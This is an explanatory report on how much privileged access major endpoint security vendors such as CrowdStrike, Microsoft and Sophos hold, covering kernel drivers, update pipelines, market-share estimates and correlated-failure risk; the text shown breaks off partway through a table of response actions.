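# How much privileged access the largest endpoint security vendors hold, and what AI decision-making changes

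## What endpoint security software does and how its reach can be measured

Endpoint security software protects endpoints, which are the computers that people and services use directly, such as laptops, desktops and servers. It looks for signs of an attack on each machine and can block what it finds. The category includes antivirus programs, which mainly check files, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which also record what programs do, so they can detect an attack from how programs behave even when no file looks suspicious. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne, Sophos and other companies sell endpoint security software to businesses and governments.

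A typical product combines a sensor on each machine with a service in the vendor's data centres (the cloud), which collects reports from all the sensors and sends back rules and settings. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that software of this kind usually has "elevated privileges" and lists it as critical software, along with operating systems and web browsers.

This arrangement lets a vendor change, from one place, how millions of computers belonging to other organisations behave, using rights that ordinary programs lack. In July 2024, one faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to the figure members of Congress used in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the printed record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on the failure.

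### From launch to block

Suppose an employee downloads and double-clicks a file that looks like an invoice but is really a program nobody at the company has run before.

Windows starts a program by creating a process and, inside it, a thread, the sequence of instructions that the processor will carry out. Most sensors include a kernel driver, software that Windows loads into the core of the operating system, and a driver can register to be notified of every launch. According to Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine*, a reference page for programmers, Windows calls the driver after it has created the first thread but before the thread begins to run. If the driver writes an error code into the record that Windows passes to it, the launch fails, so the security product can block a suspicious program before it has done anything. Drivers can get similar notices when a program creates, changes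 or deletes a file.

The sensor now has to classify the event. Microsoft Defender, the security software that comes with Windows, uses small machine-learning models on the machine, along with analysis of the program's behaviour and more traditional detection rules. CrowdStrike's sensor, Falcon, also uses past events. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how Falcon filters events into a local store that links them to one another, and checks new activity against that context. The context can change the classification. For example, a command window that opens by itself is unremarkable on an administrator's laptop, but more suspicious if it opens a second after an unknown download.

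Local checks are often enough to decide whether a file is malicious. When they aren't, Defender sends a description of the file to the cloud. Microsoft says the description includes the file's digital fingerprints, who signed it, which program launched it, the address it came from and the changes it has made to the system. The cloud service can often return a verdict within milliseconds. If it needs more information, it can request the file itself. By default, the sensor uploads file types that seldom contain personal data, such as .exe programs, and asks the user's permission to upload files that probably do contain it. Microsoft's systems can then scan the sample, run it under observation and analyze it with models too large for a laptop.

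Meanwhile, the employee waits for the file to open. The files scanned this way are mostly unfamiliar programs, scripts and macros from the internet, according to Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?*, which is written for home users. Defender can hold such a file for up to 10 seconds by default, and an administrator can add up to 50 more. After that, the file may run. In some cases Defender does not hold the file, and the program opens while the analysis continues.

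If the verdict is "malicious", the sensor blocks the file. Blocking is a response action, meaning something the software does to a machine beyond observing it. Falcon may observe, report or prevent the same behaviour, depending on the policy the customer has set.

### Kernel mode and user mode

A processor running Windows switches between user mode and kernel mode. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own private range of memory addresses and cannot alter another program's data or access the operating system's addresses. Core parts of Windows and many drivers run in kernel mode, where all code shares a single range of addresses. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that a crash in a user-mode program does not affect other programs or the operating system, but a crash in a kernel-mode driver crashes the entire operating system.

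The same mistake, such as trying to read from an invalid memory address, can have different consequences in user mode and kernel mode. In user mode, Windows can close the program and keep running, because the damage cannot have spread. In kernel mode, the faulty code could have overwritten anything, so Windows deliberately stops the machine and shows a blue screen. It does this "to prevent damage", according to *Exploring malicious Windows drivers*, a guide from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco.

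Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, published after the July 2024 failure, gives several reasons why vendors built security products into the kernel despite that drawback. A driver can monitor activity across the whole system. It can also load early in the start-up sequence, before malicious software that hides there, and Windows has a special class of driver for this purpose. A driver is harder to disable than a product that runs entirely as ordinary programs, which matters because an intruder who has gained administrator rights will usually try to disable the security software first. Finally, a driver is faster, which helps when a sensor has to inspect heavy network traffic.

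Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Microsoft concedes that vendors could move much data collection and analysis out of the kernel without losing performance. Early loading is a real advantage, but a driver that starts before malware also starts before most repair tools, so a faulty one may crash the machine again at every restart. Visibility and resistance to tampering are the strongest reasons. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, relied on both at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, where he testified that securing an operating system without kernel access would be "very difficult". When Representative Laurel Lee asked whether kernel access was the only way possible, Meyers made the weaker claim that it was the industry standard.

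Both companies have a stake in the answer, since CrowdStrike has built its product around a kernel driver, while Microsoft controls the kernel and sells a rival product. They disagree more about how much of the security software needs to be in the kernel than about whether any of it does. Microsoft recommends a small kernel component that collects data and enforces decisions. Everything else, including the code that reads new detection rules, would run in user mode, where it can fail and restart. Since 17 November 2026, Windows 11 has also let security products monitor and block activity from user mode, as Microsoft's *What's next* announced. Most of the vendors it names plan to adopt this method only in 2027.

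### Sensor releases and content updates

A vendor can update its sensor with a sensor release, which replaces the program code, or with a content update, which is a file of detection rules or settings that changes what the existing code does. The two differ in how often they arrive, how much testing they get and who controls their timing.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how sensor releases and content updates reached customers as of July 2024. A new version of the Falcon sensor went through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to receive it early, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind on any part of their fleet. Content updates followed a much shorter path. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote them, and a program called the Content Validator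 checked them before release.

The sensor's code defines a fixed set of fields for the features of a given type of event. When engineers learn of a new attack, they write content that fills in those fields with patterns to match, and the sensor's interpreter compares the patterns with activity on the machine. This requires no new code, so a rule can reach customers the same day. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike issued 10 to 12 such updates daily, and that before the failure each went to all customers "in one session". The company has since moved to a staged rollout, in which an update goes first to a small group of machines and spreads only if they keep working properly.

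CrowdStrike stressed that this content was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That describes the file accurately but is not much help in judging risk, because code in the kernel reads the file and acts on it, and unusual content can put that code into a situation that no one has tested. CrowdStrike now seems to accept this, as Meyers told the committee that the company now treats content updates as code.

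Microsoft divides its updates differently. Defender's monthly software and driver updates may change kernel components. Its detection updates can come several times a day, too often for the same long testing, so Microsoft delivers them only to parts of Defender that run in user mode, according to *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*. This greatly reduces the risk that a bad detection update will crash Windows, but a bad rule can still block a harmless program on every machine that receives it.

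A vendor can also change how its software treats a file without updating the machine. When Defender holds a file and waits for the cloud's verdict, a change to the cloud models can change the outcome at the next query. Falcon's on-sensor machine-learning models, by contrast, are updated with sensor releases. How quickly a vendor can alter a model's decisions therefore depends heavily on where the model runs.

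### Four quantities that make up reach

A vendor's reach is the combination of how many machines its software covers, what the software is allowed to do on each one, how quickly the vendor can change the software's behaviour, and how long it takes to undo a change.

The number of machines is the installed base, meaning machines on which the software is running. The number affected by a particular update is usually smaller, since a laptop that is switched off while a bad file is being distributed doesn't receive it. Permitted actions are harder to count, and a list of them is more useful than a score. The list should cover everything the software can do, including actions a customer has disabled, because a customer's policy may limit a sensor to reporting even though the code for blocking is installed on the machine.

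Speed is measured as the time from the vendor's decision until most machines behave differently. Vendors stage rollouts to lengthen this time so that faults can show up. The time to undo a change is measured until the machines work again, which may be long after the vendor has withdrawn the update. In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but about ten days passed before it could report that roughly 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

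People usually describe a vendor's size by its market share instead. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited CrowdStrike's 17.7% share of an $8.6 billion market. That is a share of revenue, and it indicates little about any of the four quantities. An example with two invented vendors, Wide and Deep, which together make up the whole market, shows how far revenue share can mislead.

| | Wide | Deep |
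|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 million | 5 million |
| Yearly price per machine | $2 | $60 |
| Share of machines | 95% | 5% |
| Share of revenue | 40% | 60% |
| Permitted actions | Quarantine a file, from user mode | Stop any program or cut the machine off from the network, with a kernel driver |
| Speed of change | One week, starting with 1% of machines | One hour, all machines |
| Time to undo | One hour, automatic | Two days, by hand at each machine |

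Deep has more revenue than Wide, but Wide's software runs on twenty times as many machines. Suppose each company sends out a faulty update. Wide notices the problem in its first group, so 1 million machines lose the use of one program for an hour, a total of 1 million machine-hours of fairly mild disruption. Deep's update crashes all 5 million of its machines for 48 hours, or 240 million machine-hours with no working computer. Deep therefore does at least 240 times as much damage, despite running on far fewer machines.

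Wide's advantage depends on its staged rollout, though. If it sent the same update to everyone at once, its figure would rise from 1 million machine-hours to 100 million, while both of its market shares would stay the same. Wide is also the more powerful of the two for some purposes. Someone who wanted to remove one program from as many computers as possible would rather control Wide, because its single permitted action is enough to do that. Which vendor has more reach depends on the harm one is worried about, so it is better to keep the four quantities separate than to multiply them into a single number.

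Reach is relevant to arguments about AI because the access a system starts with may matter as much as its ability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat a system's deployment setting, the means of action available to it and its permissions as sources of risk separate from its capabilities. A model of modest ability that made decisions for software on millions of machines could therefore be a greater concern than a much more able one with no access to any of them.

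## How many machines each vendor's software runs on

Endpoint security vendors publish their revenue and sometimes their customer numbers, but rarely how many machines their software runs on. Anyone who wants that number has to estimate it from what customers spend, what they pay per machine, how many organisations are customers, and any minimum that the number of machines must exceed.

The estimate also needs a definition of a machine. Laptops count, but phones run security software too, and so do virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. A company with a few dozen physical servers may have sensors on several hundred virtual ones. What to include depends on what the estimate is for. For a fault like the one in July 2024, which crashed only Windows machines, the Macs and Linux servers running a vendor's software are irrelevant.

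### What organisations spent in 2022

The research firm IDC sells detailed estimates of each vendor's revenue. Its report *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022* (Suby, 2023) estimated that businesses and public bodies spent $13.1 billion on endpoint security in 2022, 29% more than in 2021. About $10.3 billion went on what IDC calls modern endpoint security, meaning products for PCs, laptops, phones and tablets, and about $2.9 billion went on products for physical and virtual servers.

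| Vendor | Modern endpoint revenue, 2022 ($ million) | Share | Server security revenue, 2022 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,300 | 22.4% | 180 | 6.3% |
| CrowdStrike | 1,824 | 17.8% | 154 | 5.4% |
| Trellix | 683 | 6.7% | 122 | 4.3% |
| Trend Micro | 564 | 5.5% | 431 | 15.1% |
| Sophos | 432 | 4.2% | 78 | 2.7% |
| SentinelOne | 345 | 3.4% | 52 | 1.8% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 264 | 2.6% | 202 | 7.1% |
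| All vendors | 10,251 | 100% | 2,855 | 100% |

Microsoft and CrowdStrike were far ahead on PCs and other personal devices, where the next vendor, Trellix, had 6.7%. Trend Micro led on servers with 15.1%, and CrowdStrike came fifth. A single server may support thousands of people, so a vendor whose software runs on many laptops but few servers could cause less disruption than its total suggests.

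However, when a vendor sells protection for physical servers in the same package as protection for laptops, IDC counts all the money as modern endpoint revenue, so CrowdStrike's 5.4% may understate its presence on servers. All of these numbers are estimates. Suby combined company accounts, interviews with vendors and surveys of buyers, and used modelling to fill the gaps.

### Why published shares disagree

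Which company ranks first depends on the period measured. From July 2021 to June 2022, CrowdStrike led with 17.7% of the market, and Microsoft had 16.4% (Suby, 2023, *Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Shares, July 2021–June 2022*). For calendar year 2022, Microsoft led by nearly five percentage points. The two periods overlap by six months, yet Microsoft's revenue was $879 million higher in the later one.

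Both companies advertise the figures that favor them. On its download page, *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022*, CrowdStrike still presents its 17.7% share as first place. Representative Swalwell quoted the same figure at the House hearing, when it was more than two years old. Microsoft cites later IDC reports, which put its share at 25.8% for 2023 and 28.6% for 2024.

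Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 22.4% to 25.8% in 2023, an increase of about 15%. Microsoft described this as a 40.7% increase in share, but that figure is probably its growth in revenue. The company also took the 25.8% to mean that more customers use its product than any other vendor's, which doesn't follow from a share of revenue.

A comparable figure for CrowdStrike is hard to find after 2022. The closest is an estimate by Gartner, a rival research firm, that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of an $18 billion market, as reported in IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026). CrowdStrike's share is probably higher than the 11% or so left after subtracting Microsoft's 28.6%. An 11% share would be worth roughly $2 billion, hardly more than Suby's estimate of CrowdStrike's endpoint and server revenue for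 2022. But the yearly value of all CrowdStrike's subscriptions had reached $5.25 billion by January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike beats earnings and revenue estimates, issues in-line fiscal 2027 outlook* (2026). Some of that growth came from products outside endpoint security, but probably not all of it.

The subtraction goes wrong because the two firms measure different markets. Gartner's definition includes some servers, while IDC mostly counts servers separately. In IDC's 2022 figures, adding servers lowers the combined share of Microsoft and CrowdStrike from 40.2% to 34.0%, because both have smaller shares of the server market. If the same six-point gap applies now, Gartner's 40% corresponds to about 46% in IDC's narrower market, which would leave CrowdStrike with 17% or 18%. This estimate is rough because the figures are from different years and the two firms may count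 different portions of Microsoft's revenue from software bundles. Still, it suggests that CrowdStrike has roughly kept its share while Microsoft's has grown.

### From revenue to machines

A vendor's share of revenue equals its share of machines only if it charges the average price per machine. In *Magic Quadrant for Endpoint Protection Platforms*, Gartner's yearly comparison of vendors, Mirolyubov and Hinner (2024) rated CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne as more expensive than average. They rated Bitdefender, Check Point, Cisco, Cybereason, Fortinet and WithSecure as generally cheaper than average. Revenue figures therefore overstate the first group's share of machines and understate the second group's.

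The Gartner comparison also contains a rare count of machines. It included only vendors with more than 7.5 million licensed endpoints under active management on 29 April 2024. Fifteen vendors qualified, so together they had at least 112 million, although a machine running two of these vendors' products would be counted twice.

This minimum implies a ceiling on price. Bitdefender was one of the fifteen, and Suby put its 2022 endpoint revenue at $138 million, or about $18 per machine per year if it had the minimum of 7.5 million machines. The true figure was lower if Bitdefender had more machines, and the ceiling was a little higher if its revenue grew before April 2024.

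CrowdStrike's revenue from endpoints and servers in 2022 was $1.98 billion. At Bitdefender's maximum of $18 it would have had about 108 million machines, but CrowdStrike charges more than that. Its actual average price isn't public, so the best one can do is try several:

| Assumed yearly revenue per machine | Implied CrowdStrike machines, 2022 |
|---|---|
| $30 | 66 million |
| $60 | 33 million |
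| $100 | 20 million |

The range of 20 to 66 million machines is wide but consistent with the 8.5 million crashes of July 2024, which set a lower bound on CrowdStrike's Windows base. CrowdStrike's 2022 revenue was 14 times Bitdefender's, but at $60 per machine, CrowdStrike would have had at most about four and a half times as many machines.

Updating the estimate with CrowdStrike's newer, larger revenue would be unreliable, because the company increasingly earns more from the machines it already covers. Falcon is a single sensor with 33 optional products, called modules, that customers can switch on without installing anything else. According to Suby, 24% of subscription customers had at least six modules in January 2021 and 39% had them two years later. CrowdStrike (2026) put the figure at 51% for July 2026. A customer that goes from three modules to six may pay much more while its number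 of machines stays the same.

Growth among existing customers is ambiguous for the same reason. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, gives a net retention rate of 115%, which means that customers from a year earlier were paying 15% more in total, after subtracting revenue lost from those who had left or cut back. Some had bought more modules and others had put Falcon on more machines, and the rate combines the two.

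Services and exchange rates also distort revenue as a measure of how many machines run a vendor's software. Many vendors sell a service in which their own analysts watch the customer's machines around the clock. IDC includes that money when a customer buys the service and the software together, so part of a vendor's "endpoint" revenue may be payment for analysts' time. And because IDC reports in dollars, a vendor that sells mostly in other currencies loses share when the dollar rises, even if its software runs on just as many machines. ESET, a Slovak company, grew 3.5% in the year to June 2022, but Suby calculated that it would have grown 7.3% at constant exchange rates.

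### Microsoft's installed base

Dividing revenue by price gives a poor estimate of Microsoft's installed base, because many of its customers don't pay separately for Defender. Windows includes Defender Antivirus, so a business that has never bought a security product may still rely on it. That business's machines count toward the installed base but add no identifiable revenue to IDC's table.

Microsoft also sells a more capable business version, Defender for Endpoint, in two tiers. In January 2022 it added the lower tier, Plan 1, to Microsoft 365 E3, a subscription that large organisations buy mainly for email, Office programs and device management. Existing subscribers could use Plan 1 at no extra cost. In March it added Defender for Business, a version for companies with up to 300 users, to a similar subscription for small firms. Suby thought the expanded Defender range was the main reason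 for Microsoft's rise that year, when its total endpoint and server revenue more than doubled.

Bundling can make revenue overstate or understate the number of machines a vendor's software protects. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, subscribes to Microsoft 365 E3 for the email and Office programs, and pays CrowdStrike to protect the laptops with Falcon. An analyst who credits part of the subscription price to Defender will record endpoint revenue for Microsoft, even though the company never turned on Defender's Plan 1. If the company then drops Falcon and switches to Plan 1, Microsoft gains 10,000 actively protected machines, but the company's payment to Microsoft may not change.

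A licence also doesn't show how much of Defender is running. Endpoint detection and response comes with Plan 2 but not Plan 1. Of three identical Windows laptops, one might have only the free antivirus, another Plan 1 and the third Plan 2, and Microsoft would be able to do different things on each. Counting every machine with some form of Defender almost certainly puts Microsoft first by a wide margin. Counting only machines where Defender for Endpoint is the main protection would give a much smaller number, and IDC's revenue shares aren't enough to estimate it well.

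### Customers and sectors

CrowdStrike says that more than 88,000 organisations used its products at the end of January 2026. Suby reported that it had 23,019 subscription customers at the end of January 2023. It is unclear how much of this nearly fourfold increase is real, because the newer figure includes organisations that get Falcon through a managed security provider (a company that runs security for others), while the older one apparently used a narrower definition.

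Estimating the number of machines from the number of customers requires the average number of machines per customer, which CrowdStrike doesn't disclose. The 88,000 organisations would have 8.8 million machines at an average of 100 each, or 88 million at an average of 1,000. Deriving the average from revenue provides no independent check on the earlier estimate, because the number of customers cancels out, leaving revenue divided by price again. CrowdStrike's $5.25 billion of yearly subscriptions comes to about $60,000 per organisation, which at $100 per machine would mean 600 machines each, or about 53 million altogether. That total is probably too high for the assumed price, because part of the $5.25 billion pays for products unrelated to endpoints.

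A large customer may also have Falcon on only some of its machines. CrowdStrike says some new customers install it across the organisation straight away, while others start with a few business units and add machines later. Seeing a bank or an airline on a customer list is therefore weak evidence of how much of that company would stop if Falcon failed.

CrowdStrike's annual report is more specific about government, stating that 25 of the 50 US states have "standardized" on its platform "at the enterprise level". CrowdStrike is also on a list of approved products for a federal programme that supplies security tools to government agencies. A state may standardise on Falcon without installing it on every computer, and its cities and school districts often buy their own software. Still, although CrowdStrike has only an 18% share of worldwide revenue, the claim about the states suggests that one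 bad update could disrupt offices in half of the state governments on the same day.

### Concentration and correlated failure

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with 100 equal sellers scores 100.

For modern endpoint security in 2022, the squares of vendors' percentage shares of revenue add up to roughly 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines. Microsoft contributes 22.4² ≈ 502, CrowdStrike 17.8² ≈ 317 and Trellix 6.7² ≈ 45. The other 16 vendors that Suby lists add about 124. The remaining 13.8% of revenue went to small vendors with at most around 1% each, so they add no more than about 14. The same calculation for servers gives about 500.

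Later changes have raised the index, but it is still well below the threshold. Broadcom's purchase of VMware combined vendors with shares of 2.8% and 3.8%, which adds about 21 points. Microsoft's growth raised the index more. With Microsoft at 28.6%, and assuming that CrowdStrike kept its 2022 share, the index would be about 1,300.

IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) likewise describes the market as fragmented, with no single vendor dominating. This is relevant to risk as well as competition. Microsoft receives less than half of spending, and CrowdStrike receives less than Microsoft. If any one paid product failed everywhere at once, most business computers would probably keep working.

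The 1,800 threshold, however, is meant to identify markets where sellers might be able to raise prices. If a vendor with many rivals doubles its price, its customers can switch to a competitor when their contracts end, and the fear of losing them restrains the vendor. A correlated failure, in which many machines fail together because they share a cause, can happen within minutes, which is too fast for a hospital to protect its computers by switching to one of the 18 other vendors.

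Concentration makes such failures rarer but larger. Suppose every vendor has a 1-in-20 chance each year of crashing all its machines. If 20 vendors have 5% of the machines each, then on average one vendor fails each year and 5% of machines crash. If a single vendor has all the machines, the yearly average is still 5%, but every machine crashes together about once every 20 years. This is much worse, because no organisation is left to take over the work of others, and technicians have to deal with every machine instead of concentrating on 5% of them.

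When calculated from shares of machines rather than revenue, the index rises as failures become rarer and larger, but it is still a poor measure of the worst case. Ten equal vendors have an index of 1,000, and the largest failure of a single vendor affects 10% of machines. A market in which one vendor has 30% and seventy others have 1% each has a lower index, 970, but the largest failure affects 30% of machines. The largest vendor's share of machines is therefore the first figure to check when assessing the risk of correlated failure.

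A worldwide average can also hide groups of customers that mostly use the same product. IDC found that market shares differ by customer size across seven groups, from organisations with fewer than 100 protected endpoints to those with more than 10,000. A vendor with 15% of all machines could have 40% of the machines at very large organisations, including the banks, airlines and hospital chains that many other people depend on. The same can happen within an industry or a region.

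The calculation also treats vendors as independent, which they may not be. Gartner allowed vendors in its comparison to use another company's detection technology, as long as it wasn't their main method of protection. If several products contain the same component, a fault in it could affect customers who believed they had chosen different suppliers. A change to Windows that exposed the same weakness in several sensors could do the same.

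Mike Jude, IDC's research director for endpoint protection, thinks consolidation can improve efficiency and resilience. This is plausible for a single organisation, because a small security team can manage two products better than ten. But if thousands of organisations consolidate on the same few vendors, more of them may be exposed to the same mistake, even if each becomes easier to defend.

Consolidation can also extend a vendor's influence without changing its share of endpoints. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, the largest acquisition on record in cybersecurity (Eddy and Walker, 2026, *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market*). Zscaler sells network security and controls on who may connect to a company's applications. It isn't among the endpoint vendors in IDC's 2022 table, so the purchase would barely change the index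 for that market. But a customer of both companies would depend on one supplier for the security software on its laptops and for those laptops' connection to its applications.

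## What the software can do on each machine

Endpoint security software takes some actions on a machine automatically. For example, its sensor can block a file within milliseconds using rules it already has. A person orders the rest, called response actions, from the vendor's web console, sometimes hours after an attack began.

Sophos has described its own software in more detail than most vendors. In *Driving lessons*, Reed lists the five kernel drivers in its Windows product, Intercept X Advanced, as of release 2024.2. In *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, Watkiss explains why Sophos uses them. Both write for Sophos and defend its use of the kernel, but anyone who runs the product can check which drivers it installs.

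### Five drivers on a Windows machine

| Sophos driver | When it starts | What it sees | What it can block or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SophosEL | Before other vendors' drivers | Drivers that load at start-up | Drivers on a Sophos blocklist |
| SophosED | Early in start-up | File and program activity | Activity that Sophos judges malicious, and changes to Sophos's own files and settings |
| Hmpalert | Later in start-up | File changes and program launches | Mass encryption of files by ransomware, and some techniques for exploiting software flaws |
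| Sntp | Later in start-up | Web traffic, address lookups and other connections | Web pages and connections, including their contents |
| SophosZtnaTap | Only when needed | Lookups of a company's internal applications | The route that traffic to those applications takes |

SophosEL is an early-launch driver. When Windows starts, it has to load the drivers that the machine needs to reach its own disk before any ordinary antivirus program is running, and any of these drivers could be malicious. Windows therefore starts the security vendor's early-launch driver first and gives it a description of each of the others, including the file's digital fingerprint and certificate. The early-launch driver classifies each one as good, bad or unknown. Microsoft's *ELAM Driver Requirements* limits it to half a millisecond per driver and 128 kB of memory for itself and its data, which allows little more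 than looking each driver up in a list.

Windows makes the final decision on which drivers to start. By default it starts good and unknown drivers, as well as bad ones that the machine can't boot without, according to STIG Viewer's *Early Launch Antimalware, Boot-Start Driver Initialization Policy must prevent boot drivers* (2026), which reproduces a security checklist for Windows 11. But if the main security driver has failed to load, the early-launch driver can report an error that makes Windows crash on purpose instead of running unprotected. Otherwise the early-launch driver unloads once start-up is complete.

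When the user-mode part of the product detects a malicious driver, it adds the driver to SophosEL's blocklist, and SophosEL blocks it from loading at the next start. Drivers that carry Microsoft's or Sophos's own signature are exempt, which reduces the risk that a mistaken entry will stop Windows from starting.

SophosED, the main driver, is a file-system filter. It sits between programs and the disk, so requests to open, read, write or rename files pass through it. According to Microsoft's *About file system filter drivers*, a filter can log, observe, modify or prevent such requests. Encryption products use the same position to scramble data as programs write it. A filter can therefore read and alter the contents of files as well as refuse access to them.

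Drivers can also block program launches, as in the invoice example, and Windows gives them similar control over the registry, the database where Windows and many programs keep their settings. A driver can block a registry change, such as one that would make a malicious program start with Windows. It can also carry out the request itself. Windows then reports success to the program that made the request, according to Microsoft's *Handling notifications*, so the program relies on a result from the security vendor's code.

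The SophosED driver makes few of these decisions alone. For some events, it suspends the activity until a Sophos service in user mode replies, and for others it adds a record to a queue and lets the activity continue. While the machine is running, the user-mode software can change which events the driver reports for each program and how long the driver waits for a reply.

SophosED and Hmpalert also insert Sophos code into newly started programs, where it observes the requests those programs make to Windows. A fault in this code would normally crash only the program it runs in, but if it crashed every program the employee opened, the laptop would be of little use even if Windows itself kept running.

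Sntp uses the Windows Filtering Platform, the part of Windows that controls network traffic. The platform has about 60 points where it can check traffic, roughly 50 of them in the kernel. A vendor doesn't need a driver for simple rules, such as refusing all connections from one program, because a user-mode program can add the rule and Windows will enforce it. Microsoft's *Windows Filtering Platform architecture overview* reserves kernel code for deeper work, such as inspecting or changing the contents of a connection. Microsoft's *Introduction to Windows Filtering Platform Callout Drivers* gives the example of a parental control product that removes particular words from a web page. Sntp intercepts the traffic, but Sophos's user-mode programs analyze it and can send back a replacement, such as a page telling the user that Sophos has blocked the site.

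Windows also protects the user-mode part of security products. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* describes a protected service, which loads only code that carries Microsoft's or the vendor's approved signature. Ordinary programs can't write to its memory, and even an administrator can't stop it directly. To stop it for an update, the service's own code has to accept the request. To get this protection, a vendor needs an early-launch driver that contains the fingerprints of its signing certificates. Watkiss adds that a vendor needs the same protection to register its product as the machine's antivirus, which turns Defender off. A vendor that moved all its detection into user mode would therefore still have had a reason to keep one driver.

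The number of drivers a product installs is a poor measure of its power. Microsoft counted four driver modules in CrowdStrike's Falcon when it examined the July 2024 crashes, including an early-launch driver and a file-system filter. Sophos has five drivers, but that doesn't make Falcon less powerful. One of the five, SophosZtnaTap, does nothing unless the customer uses Sophos's remote-access product, while a single file-system filter can affect almost everything on the machine.

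### The same powers on macOS and Linux

Apple has moved security products out of the kernel without taking away their ability to block actions. Its Endpoint Security framework, introduced in 2019, sends events to a sensor in user mode. Some events only notify the sensor of what has happened, while others require its permission before an action can proceed. When a program tries to open a file, for instance, the macOS kernel holds the request and sends the sensor details of the program and the file. The sensor can allow the request, refuse it, or let the program read the file but not change it.

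Every request for permission has a deadline. If the sensor misses it, macOS ends the sensor's process and lets the operation continue, as Apple's *Build an Endpoint Security app* (2020) explains. macOS then restarts the sensor if the vendor has packaged it as a system extension. A bug that freezes or crashes the sensor is therefore unlikely to take down the whole Mac. But when several security products answer the same request, macOS applies the most restrictive answer, so one product with a bad rule can block a program that all the others would allow.

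Apple's *es_event_type_t*, a reference page for programmers, lists 44 operations that need permission, including running a program, renaming or deleting a file, changing the system clock and sending a signal to another program. In 2026 macOS 26.4 added network connections, though Apple released the new events without documentation, according to the security company Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events*. If the sensor is a system extension, it also resists removal much as a protected Windows service does, because even the Mac's most privileged user can't unload it.

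Apple decides which companies may use the framework. The user then has to approve the installation and give the sensor access to the whole disk, but an organisation that manages its Macs centrally can approve both for every Mac at once.

The change was hard for vendors. Apple introduced the new interfaces a year before it made them compulsory, but Watkiss complains that at first they couldn't replace kernel code in a real product, and that many important functions arrived late in testing. Watkiss describes the experience of one vendor, Sophos, which had an interest in a slower transition. Sophos did complete the transition, so the difficulties aren't evidence that blocking from user mode is impractical. Kernel code can still run on a Mac if the customer turns off several of the system's security features, which few have wanted to do.

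Linux takes a third approach, called eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Before a program can run, the kernel's verifier checks it and rejects it if it breaks certain rules, such as the limits on which memory it may read. Sophos uses eBPF programs to collect events about files, programs and network connections, and analyzes those events in user mode. The verifier's rules keep eBPF programs simple. Watkiss notes that these programs can't search text for a pattern, which is a basic part of most malware detection.

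Watkiss concludes that a Windows version of eBPF would be better at collecting events than at supporting a user-mode service that approves or blocks them. eBPF can still block actions, at least on Linux. A privileged user there can attach eBPF programs to the points where the kernel makes security decisions and enforce rules across the whole system, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020). This method suits fixed rules, such as "this program may not open that file", but not decisions that depend on a large machine-learning model, because the model would have to run somewhere else while the kernel waited.

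Sophos replaced its own Linux file-scanning driver with fanotify, a built-in interface that reports file activity. Its current products scan in the background, so a malicious file may open before Sophos acts on it. This protects less well than blocking the file first, but the customer doesn't need a vendor's driver in the kernel.

Carbon Black, now owned by Broadcom, collects events on Linux with eBPF and no driver (Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor*). CrowdStrike and Trend Micro both support kernel mode and user mode on Linux, but Trend Micro promises full protection only in kernel mode (Trend Micro's *User mode solution*).

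A kernel driver also needs maintenance, because it may not work with a new version of the kernel. Duke OIT's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)*, a university help page, repeats CrowdStrike's advice to turn off automatic kernel updates until Falcon supports the new version. Those updates often contain security fixes, so waiting for Falcon to support them can leave other flaws unpatched for longer.

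### What an analyst can do from the console

Suppose the sensor allowed the program that looked like an invoice, and 20 minutes later an analyst at the company sees the program contacting an unfamiliar server. The analyst opens the vendor's web console and selects the employee's laptop. The sensor is already connected to the vendor's cloud, so it can receive instructions even if the laptop is in a hotel.

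The analyst would probably begin with containment. The sensor blocks the laptop's network traffic, except for its connection to the vendor's cloud and any other addresses the company has chosen to keep open. The cloud connection lets the analyst keep investigating and reconnect the laptop later. The analyst can then stop the program and quarantine its file by moving it to a protected store where nobody can run it by accident.

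Finally, the analyst can open a remote command session, which CrowdStrike calls Real Time Response and Microsoft calls live response. In it, the analyst can list running programs, copy files from the laptop for examination, delete files and run scripts. This is the broadest of the four response actions because a script with administrator rights can stop programs, remove files and change network settings, which covers most of what the other three can do.

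The table compares these with the automatic forms of blocking. Vendors build their products differently, so the second column shows what Windows generally requires, not how each product works.

| Action | Does it need the vendor's kernel code on Windows? | Can someone trigger it remotely? | Who authorises it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a driver at start-up | Yes | Only in advance, through rules | Vendor writes the rules; customer sets exceptions; Windows policy decides |
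| Block a program before it runs | Yes, until November 2026 | Only in advance, through rules or policy | Vendor writes the rules; customer chooses whether to block or only report |
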